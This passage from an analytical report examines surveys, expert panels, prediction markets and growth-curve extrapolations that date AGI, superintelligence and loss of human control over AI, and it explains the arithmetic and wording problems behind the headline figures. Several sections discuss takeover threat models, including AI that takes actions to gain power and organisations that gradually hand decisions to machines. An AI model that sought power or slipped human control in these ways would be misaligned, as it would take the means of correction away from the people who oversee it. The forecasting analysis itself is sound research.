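The last column is the source of the widely quoted statement that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These percentages are the share of researchers who hold that view, so reporting them as a 38–51% chance of extinction would be wrong.

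None of the three direct questions separates extinction from disempowerment, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone could give the same answer as someone who expects people to live on with no say in their future. This is awkward for readers interested in loss of control, because disempowerment is loss of control, while extinction may only be a consequence of it.

The answers about control are also inconsistent with the others. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable. Yet the group asked about inability to control gave the higher median. A plausible explanation is that the words "inability to control" bring a particular story to mind, and a vivid story seems more likely than a vague one.

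The medians of 5% and 10% make this effect look bigger than it was. When people favour round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or more. Here the shares giving such answers were 47% and 51%.

In the same survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes of HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Results also differ between published surveys of similar groups. According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was only 2% in a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers.

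Some surveys avoid probabilities. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners about advanced AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. That majority would include both a respondent who sees a 1% risk and tolerates none and one who sees a 30% risk and tolerates 20%. The result is therefore informative about policy but can't be converted into a probability or a date. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

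### How long after human-level AI

Many takeover scenarios depend on AI becoming far more capable than people, so the delay between HLMI and superintelligence matters. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom's abstract summarizes this as an expectation of superintelligence in less than thirty years. This summary fits the whole sample but not the most cited authors, who gave a 50% chance within thirty years. Participants in the AGI conferences gave a 90% chance.

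The matching AI Impacts figures from 2023 are 10% and 60%, but they are for a harder test, which requires AI to be vastly better than people at all professions. The thirty-year figure was 50% in 2016.

Nobody in either poll estimated the delay itself. One can get a rough figure by drawing a straight line between the two median answers and finding where it reaches 50%:

delay = 2 + 28 × (50 − 10) ÷ (P₃₀ − 10)

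Here P₃₀ is the percentage given for thirty years. The result is about 19 years for Müller and Bostrom's sample and about 24 for the AI Impacts sample. The calculation assumes a straight line, which is a poor assumption if most people expect superintelligence either very soon after HLMI or not for a long time. But it shows that the typical respondent was not predicting a sudden jump.

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues also presented an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up its own improvement, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI),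 and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. These researchers therefore take an "intelligence explosion" seriously but don't expect one immediately after HLMI.

All these questions measure time from the day HLMI arrives, but there may be no single day when that happens. Google DeepMind (2026) examined four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up, new approaches to AI, systems improving themselves, and large groups of AI agents working together. Its researchers left open whether bottlenecks on these routes would have a negligible or a substantial effect, and they warned that human-level AGI may not bring about one sudden change. If machines become superhuman at programming years before they can do a plumber's job, the survey questions would measure time only from the later date.

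### Extinction by 2100

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report the medians, with a 95% confidence interval for each:

| Group | Median | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
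| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The intervals show uncertainty about each group's median, not the range of opinions within the group, and the AI experts' interval is so wide that it overlaps with the superforecasters'. There were 88 superforecasters, but only 15 general existential risk experts.

Participants in the tournament were supposed to try to change each other's minds, but after months of argument neither side had moved the other much. If one group had simply been missing some facts, the discussion should have brought their forecasts closer together. The disagreement probably has more to do with how much weight people give to arguments about a technology with no close precedent, and a longer debate wouldn't necessarily resolve it.

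The tournament's 3% and the 5% that AI researchers gave for the next hundred years come from different questions. The tournament counted only extinction, while AI Impacts also included permanent disempowerment and set a deadline more than twenty years later. These differences may account for the whole gap between the two groups of AI specialists. The superforecasters' estimate is still well below both.

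Estimates of small probabilities like these depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment from the tournament's research in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates almost a million times lower than the others did. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway. If they are swayed in the same way, though, their 5% could partly reflect a habit of using 5% to mean "very unlikely".

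Researchers who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with improbable events, gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability than others did, which counts against that suspicion. Only about a tenth of the respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so this group has little influence on the overall figures. It also isn't clear whether thinking about the risk raised their estimates, since people who are already worried have more reason to spend time on the subject.

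Grace and colleagues also asked about a much closer date. Roughly 650 people estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait for which the median answer was below an even chance. A machine that seizes control would presumably need that trait, so the typical researcher in 2023 thought it less likely than not that this precondition would be met by 2043, four years before the headline HLMI date. But a machine could seek power and fail, or people could hand it power that it never sought, so the answer does not set a lower or upper limit on the chance of losing control.

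A 2022 survey of computational linguists set a longer deadline, the end of the century. In it, 36% of 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents may have interpreted "plausibly" differently, for example as a one-in-a-hundred chance or a one-in-three chance.

### When Swedes think it will happen

For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), the Umeå University sociologists Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed Swedish adults. They invited a random sample of 4,046 people and received 1,026 completed questionnaires, online or on paper, between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI development would lead to superintelligent machines that become "impossible for humans to control". Respondents who expected this then chose one of six time bands for when it would happen.

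| Expected in | Share of the 937 who answered | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1–5 years | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 6–10 years | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| 11–15 years | 7.6% | 17.1% |
| 16–20 years | 6.1% | 23.2% |
| More than 20 years | 10.8% | 34.0% |
| Never | 66.1% | |

This question comes much closer to dating loss of control than one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) does. Its running total is the share of respondents who expected uncontrollable machines by each date, and 9.5% expected them within ten years. That figure isn't the probability Swedes gave to such machines arriving by then, although the running total resembles a cumulative probability curve.

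Respondents in the Swedish survey could only choose "will" or "will not" and were not asked for a probability. Someone who sees a 30% chance that machines will escape control would reasonably choose "will not", as would a typical AI researcher who gives extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance. A third of Swedes chose "will" and the median researcher answered 5%, but this does not show that the Swedish public is more worried than the researchers.

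Two-thirds of respondents answered that an AI takeover would never happen, so a median year can be calculated only for those who think it will. Half of that group is 17% of all respondents, and the cumulative total reaches 17% at the end of the 11–15 year band, which is 2039, fifteen years after the survey. Reporting this conditional median as "Swedes expect to lose control of AI by 2039" would leave out the condition and conceal the majority who answered never.

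The survey's main weakness is its top band, which starts in 2044 and has no end, so someone thinking of 2047 chose the same box as someone thinking of 2500. Since the most widely reported forecasts lie just beyond that boundary, the survey can't show whether the public agrees with them. It also can't be used to calculate a mean date. One more band, for 21 to 50 years, would have helped a lot.

Fors Connolly and colleagues write in their abstract that respondents expected transformative developments such as AGI to be more than twenty years away. Their figures support this only if people who answered "never" are counted as expecting them more than twenty years away. Of the respondents who expected machines to do all jobs as well as humans at some point, about four in five expected this within twenty years. Of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, about two in three expected it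 within twenty years.

More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI that could do every job as well as humans (28%). The two answers can be consistent, since a machine might outwit people without being able to do physical jobs such as cutting hair. But some respondents were probably reacting to the words "superintelligent" and "jobs" more than thinking carefully about either event. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how informed the guesses were. The response rate was 25%, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. Among those who gave a date for uncontrollable machines, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to choose later dates, though the correlation was weak (0.14).

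### The Alan Turing Institute's five years

On 23 September 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published a report on the risks of the most advanced systems. NDTV and RIA Novosti both ran headlines about losing control of AI, *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* and *Ученые предупредили о риске потери контроля над ИИ в течение пяти лет* (2026; "Scientists warned of the risk of losing control over AI within five years").

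In the sentence both outlets quote, the institute's researchers saw a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent systems, able to outdo people at almost all important cognitive tasks, would emerge within five years. They discussed control separately, saying that "substantive human control could disappear" if AI systems devise strategies that institutions can't evaluate and act faster than organisations can respond. NDTV took "realistic possibility" from the first statement and applied it to the second.

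The five-year figure appears to rest on judgement, since neither NDTV nor Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* mentions a survey or model behind it. "Realistic possibility" is not given a probability either. It could mean a 10% chance or a 40% one, so it gives no median year for superintelligence, let alone for losing control.

The institute's researchers also wrote of "broad consensus" on the realistic possibility of catastrophic risk from AI in the short to medium term, according to Qazinform. The surveys support this only partially at best. A majority of AI researchers in 2023 gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, but with no deadline, so it is unclear whether they had the short term in mind. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is hard to reconcile with that consensus.

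The institute supplements the surveys with an account of how people might lose control. Its researchers describe a threshold at which keeping meaningful human authority requires accepting slower decisions or worse measured performance. An organisation that rejects this trade-off leaves decisions to the machine, and its staff may remain formally in charge long after they have lost the ability to judge what they are approving. The researchers also regard an AI "kill switch" as a metaphor, because engineers have yet to show that they can safely shut down systems already in use.

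## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Forecasting panels and prediction platforms collect numerical forecasts about events defined in writing beforehand, and they collect new ones as the world changes. These forecasts are easier to check than a claim that something is a "realistic possibility", which no outcome could prove wrong. The most cited panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and the most cited platform is Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and forecast. Their dates for AGI are almost two decades apart.

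### How they differ from a survey

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so its forecast date can move because the respondents have changed, whereas a panel surveys the same people again. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Because the same people answered both times, these small increases reflect changes of opinion. The panel's AGI question was new in 2026, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

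Panelists also spend longer on their answers than respondents to the AI Impacts questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert took 44 minutes in the first three surveys, and the experts' written explanations averaged 92 words.

A forecast can be scored only if everyone agrees on what counts as the event. Resolution rules settle this in advance, and they can be surprisingly strict. In spring 2026 the panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after that survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count under the rules because the models had already been released. Many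 people would still call it a restriction on safety grounds.

Platforms also reward accuracy. Metaculus scores its users, and the human participants in its seasonal tournament shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Once a platform has scored people for years, it can give more weight to those with good records, and the benefit can be large. In a Metaculus contest between its professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs, a team of the ten best programs finished only 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

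These records come from short-range questions. Most of the panel's superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In a 2015 study described by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. That result provides little evidence about whether anyone can predict the date of an event more than twenty years away.

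### The panel's 2050

The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Of the 277 who answered the survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. The mix seems to have little effect on the forecasts, since the differences between these groups in the early surveys were small and rarely statistically significant.

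Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI. To qualify, an AI system must beat the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The benchmark is human performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better tools. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system must also be commercially available, which excludes systems a company keeps for its own use. That condition makes sense for an economic forecast, but a company could lose control of a system it had never sold.

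Panelists first gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. Their dates are therefore for the panel's agreement, which could come some time after AGI itself if the panel were slow to recognise it.

The median expert gave 80% for the first part. For the second, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% removes the assumption:

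| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance in 2050 is only 40%, so 2050 is not the year by which these experts think AGI is more likely than not. That year comes when the conditional curve reaches

50% ÷ 80% = 62.5%

which is halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. On a straight line between them, the unconditional median is 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is 40% too, and their unconditional median is also later than the published year.

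This arithmetic is exact for one person but only approximate for a panel, because the person with the median answer to one part may not have the median answer to the other. Take three invented panelists:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| David | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Eva | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

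Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 28.5%. The two methods would agree if the panelists ranked in the same order on both parts. People who are surer that AGI will arrive at all probably tend to expect it sooner, so 40% is unlikely to be far off for the real panel. Being certain would require multiplying each panelist's two estimates before taking the median. The institute did something similar in its next survey, when it calculated each person's ratio of AI risk to total catastrophic risk and then took the median.

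### The two Metaculus questions

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put the easier of two questions to Metaculus users. The background text on Metaculus points to how widely the dates in expert surveys vary and says it would be nice to narrow the range. The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed seven months later. Neither is about jobs or the economy. Each sets a list of tests that a single, unified system must pass:

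| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test, in which the machine must pass for human | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, with judges trying to catch the machine out |
| Exams | 90% on puzzles about ambiguous sentences; a score in the top quarter on school-leavers' mathematics (the SAT) | At least 75% in every subject of a broad academic test and 90% on average; 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt |
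| Practical skill | Learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari from a kit |

Some of the rules are outdated. The easier question requires that the system have seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training. That condition made sense in 2020 but is hard to apply to models trained on much of the public internet. This may be partly why the question is still open, even though AI can now do far harder mathematics than the SAT tests.

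The medians have moved like this:

| Date | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | | Lifeboat Foundation |
| 21 December 2024 | December 2026 | | Metaculus |
| By February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | | Metaculus |
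| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus' list of AGI questions |

The 2023 date comes from a Lifeboat Foundation blog post, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), which notes that the date was about 25 years earlier than the one forecast in early 2020. Since 2023, the forecast date for weakly general AI has moved back by more than two and a half years. In every row, that date is between about twenty months and two and a half years after the forecast was made. In July 2026 it was 25 months away, slightly further than in December 2024.

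A forecast date can move later simply because time passes without the event happening. In December 2024, forecasters gave the event a 25% chance of happening by September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. With straight lines between those points, about 42% of the probability fell before 26 July 2026, when the question was still open. If forecasters had learned nothing else, their new median would be the date when the old curve reached 71%, halfway through the remaining 58%, which is about May 2029. Their actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, nine months earlier. So they had become slightly more optimistic about AI progress in the time still ahead, even though their median was twenty months later than in December 2024.

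The stricter date moved more than three years later between the copy saved by February 2025 and the end of October, which is more than the passage of time alone can explain. It has since moved eight months earlier. Forecasters apparently became more sceptical during 2025, but the question page doesn't show why. Metaculus lets users vote on the factors that matter most to the easier question, though one of the leading entries in October 2025, an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, appears to be a joke.

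The platform also had a forecast for the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence, with a median of 32.8 months in October 2025. This median can't simply be added to the October 2027 date for weakly general AI, which would put superintelligence in July 2030, three years before the forecast for the first general AI system. The middle half of the answers for the gap ran from 9 to 135 months, and when two delays both have such long upper tails, the median of their sum can be years later than the sum of their medians.

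### What a strict definition does to a date

In July 2026 the two Metaculus dates were four years apart, although many of the same people presumably answered both questions. A system meets a definition only when it passes the last test on the list, so every extra test can delay the date and none can bring it forward. Suppose a definition has four tests and each has an 84% chance of being passed by 2035. If the four were independent, the chance of passing all of them by then would be

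0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 50%

In practice, progress on one test usually comes with progress on the others, so the true figure would be between 50% and 84%. But one hard test can delay completion of the full set. The model car is the obvious candidate because it requires a dexterous robot.

The panel's definition has no physical tests, yet its unconditional median is about 2057, far later than the stricter Metaculus question's unconditional median of 2032. Part of the difference must come from the word "every" in the panel's definition. A machine might pass a fixed set of exams years before it could beat a very good professional in every office job, from tax law to television production. Some people doubt that even the stricter Metaculus list describes AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny play-money market, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that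 meets the criteria still won't seem general enough to be called AGI.

The rest of the difference probably comes from who answers. People choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus because the subject interests them, while the institute recruited its panel. Nobody has asked both groups to forecast under both definitions in 2026, so it is impossible to say how much of the 25-year difference comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters.

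Platforms can publish different dates even when they use the same rules. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the stricter Metaculus criteria, but it showed 2036 in April 2026, while Metaculus had shown September 2032 a month earlier. Manifold's market is small, and its figure is an expected year (a mean), so small chances of a very late date pull it later than a median.

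### What changed in the autumn

The panel's AGI forecast dates from May 2026, and some forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier. In November, the blogger Zvi collected their reactions to a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in *Quickly, There's No Time*. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Eli Lifland of AI Futures moved his median for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The panel defines AGI in similar terms, but its experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of it by 2039.

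Zvi thought the updates went in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting, since much of the evidence had been available for months. The AI Futures forecasters have long expected fast progress, so their reaction doesn't show how economists and policy researchers would respond to the same report. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, some of whom are on the panel, have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. The panel's 2050 date is best read as its opinion in the spring, and an earlier date would not be surprising if the institute repeats the question.

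### Forecasting a catastrophe

In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe caused directly by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
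|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The bottom row assumes something like HLMI by 2030, decades ahead of most of the dates in the surveys. Even then, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe this century at 10%. Because this is below 50%, the table gives a median date only on the condition that the catastrophe happens. That date is roughly 2050, since half of the 10% falls by then, as does half of the 2% in the slow world. It matches the panel's year for AGI by coincidence.

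Such a catastrophe need not involve losing control, since an AI system could cause mass deaths through an error and people could still switch it off afterwards.

The panel thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens in that period, it is as likely as not to happen by 2035, which makes the overall chance by then about 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires AI to escape human control.

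A platform could score a question about 50 deaths in the ordinary way, but extinction is different. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event probability *p* receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. The lowest total wins. Normally the best strategy is to report one's true belief. But if everyone is dead, nobody hands out the first penalty. For someone who really believes the chance of extinction is *q*, the expected penalty is therefore only

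(1 − *q*) × *p*²

This is smallest when *p* is zero, whatever *q* is. A forecaster who thinks extinction has a 30% chance therefore scores best by answering 0%. A bettor has the same incentive, because she could never collect on a winning bet on extinction. An honest forecaster may still give her true belief, but the scoring gives her no reason to.

The institute's 10% threshold avoids this problem, since most people would be alive to settle the question, but forecasters could still wait decades for an answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that gamblers don't want to wait fifty years to be paid, and researchers don't want to wait that long for results. At 4% interest, a promise of $1 in 2100 is worth about five cents today, even to someone certain of winning. The two Metaculus questions about AGI stay open until the end of 2199 unless they are settled sooner, so a user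 who thinks AGI will never come can't expect to be proved right in her lifetime.

AI forecasting programs will answer such questions without payment, and Metaculus now offers one called Autocast. Hanania tried it with Sylvain Chevalier, Metaculus' director of product, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* (December 2026), on the question of whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. An AI program won the Metaculus tournament that ended in September 2026, but the questions in it resolved within months. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the programs are probably still worse than the best human forecasters at conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if superintelligence arrived by 2030. They also said that telling a program to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress doesn't help, because it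 raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what those views would imply.

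## Extending long-run growth curves to 2045 and 2047

Two of the best-known dates in the mid-2040s come from extending historical curves. Ray Kurzweil reached 2045 by projecting how much computation a dollar will buy, and David Roodman reached 2047 by fitting an equation to twelve thousand years of economic output. Survey and panel dates depend on what people think of AI in the year they answer, whereas news about AI doesn't affect a historical curve. But the forecaster still has to choose which curve to extend and what counts as its end, and those choices can move the year by decades.

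### Kurzweil's billionfold threshold

The 2045 date goes back to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). A reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces it to three of the book's estimates:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
- The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computation by 2030, up from somewhat more than $10¹¹ when he wrote.
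- All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ each for ten billion people.

A yearly budget of $10¹² is a billion lots of $1,000, so in the early 2030s one year's new computers would add

10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second

which equals his figure for all human brains. Kurzweil does not put the singularity there. He expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, and the same budget would then buy 10³⁵, a billion times the human total. This is his threshold. In a question-and-answer text about the book, Kurzweil describes the machine intelligence created in 2045 as "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

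He waits until then because he thinks the singularity should be a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". AI Impacts objects that he never explains why this takes a factor of a billion, or why machines that matched all human brains combined wouldn't be disruptive enough. The objection seems right, and with that lower threshold the same calculation gives a date in the early 2030s.

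The date also depends on how fast computation gets cheaper. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between 2032 and 2045 requires thirty doublings, or one about every five months. Past doublings have been much slower. In remarks collected on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil claims a 75-quadrillion-fold gain in computation per dollar, after inflation, from a computer of 1939 to a recent Nvidia chip. That is about 56 doublings in roughly 85 years, or one every eighteen months. At that pace, thirty doublings starting in 2032 would take until about 2077. Kurzweil would reject a constant pace because he expects progress to keep accelerating, so the 2045 date depends on that acceleration as much as on the past trend.

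Kurzweil kept the 2045 date in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, along with his forecast of human-level AI by the end of this decade. But the size of the change he predicts is different. According to the publisher's summary, he now expects people to connect their brains to AI by 2045 and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold". In an interview quoted in Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he predicted a billionfold gain. He gave the same year for both, although a further thousandfold gain would take about four years at one doubling every five months.

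In both versions, people gain this intelligence by merging with machines, so 2045 is a poor estimate of when machines would take over. He comes closest to describing a loss of control when he says that "unenhanced human intelligence" will be unable to follow technical progress, which would be a problem for anyone who declined to merge.

Kurzweil's curve has a finite value in 2045, so his singularity is not a mathematical one. He needed a threshold to arrive at that year because nothing in the curve itself distinguishes it from other years, although some growth equations do determine a specific date.

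### Growth that reaches infinity

An exponential process grows by the same percentage every year. In a hyperbolic process, the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets bigger:

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Y is the size of the population or economy, t is time, a sets the pace and B sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is always a and Y grows exponentially, but if B is positive, the growth rate rises as Y increases.

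The easiest way to see where this leads is to follow Y^(−B), which shrinks as Y grows. Under this equation it falls by the same amount, aB, every year. Anything that falls in a straight line reaches zero on a definite date, here called t*, and Y^(−B) can be zero only if Y is infinite. Written out, the solution is

Y = [aB(t* − t)]^(−1/B)

If Y grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, by the same amount each year, so it never reaches infinity.

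Take an economy of size 1, a hundred years before t*, with B equal to 1. Each doubling then uses up half the time that is left:

| Size | Years left until t* | Next doubling takes | Next doubling at a constant growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 years | 50 years |
| 2 | 50 | 25 years | 50 years |
| 4 | 25 | 12.5 years | 50 years |
| 8 | 12.5 | 6.25 years | 50 years |
| 16 | 6.25 | about 3 years | 50 years |

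The running total of the doubling times (50, 25, 12.5 years and so on) approaches 100 years but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century. The exponential economy in the last column doubles only twice in that time and reaches size 4.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted this kind of curve to world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the number of people alive at various times between the birth of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

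N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ τ^0.99

where N is the population and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, a date that falls on about 13 November 2026. The typical error was only about 7% over two thousand years.

They justified the equation by contrasting people with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Crowded flies compete for food, and their numbers level off. People can talk to each other and cooperate against nature, so a larger population may be better at feeding itself and can grow faster. The exponent of τ in the formula is close to 1, so population behaved much like the economy in the table above, with each doubling taking about half the time left.

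The exact day was partly a joke. It was a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's birthday, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article from the university's alumni association. The fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The paper's serious purpose was to argue for limiting births, and its subtitle made the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia.

The day has now passed. The formula gave a population of about 60 trillion for the day before, when the actual population was a little over eight billion. The last column below uses the population series from Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

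| Year | Population from the 1960 formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 2019 | 23.2 billion | 7.6 billion |

For more than thirty years after the paper appeared, world population exceeded the formula's predictions. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still above the prediction in 1994, and in Roodman's series it falls below the prediction at about that time. The formula required the growth rate to keep rising, but the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, and has since halved. By about 1974 actual growth was slower than the formula's, but population stayed above the predicted level for another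 twenty years. Anyone who checked only population totals during that time would have thought the prediction was doing well, even though its central assumption had failed.

Population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20, according to UN figures that Roodman cites. He adopts the economist Oded Galor's argument that better technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each. The 2015–20 average is close to the "just a little above two children" per family that von Foerster and colleagues had recommended. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the change as a broken loop. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people, but after about 1960 the extra wealth no longer led to extra people.

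Nothing in the fit indicated this. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and they believed their own margin was about ten. The estimates were converging on the date at which the curve would end, but world population was about to stop following it.

### Roodman's data and his random term

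Roodman replaced population with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thinks it better measures the capacity to innovate, and its growth has slowed less than population growth. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people at a subsistence income of $400 each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, twice the figure for 2000.

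Roodman's model extends standard growth theory. Economists usually treat output as the product of labour, capital, skills and technology, and assume that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside their models. Roodman lets technology depend on investment, as the other three inputs do. In an example from Roodman's post, an economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. A generation later, all four inputs have doubled. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and the better technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input, which raises each from 2 to 6 and increases output ninefold, to 36.

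History is less smooth than this, so he added chance to the hyperbolic equation:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

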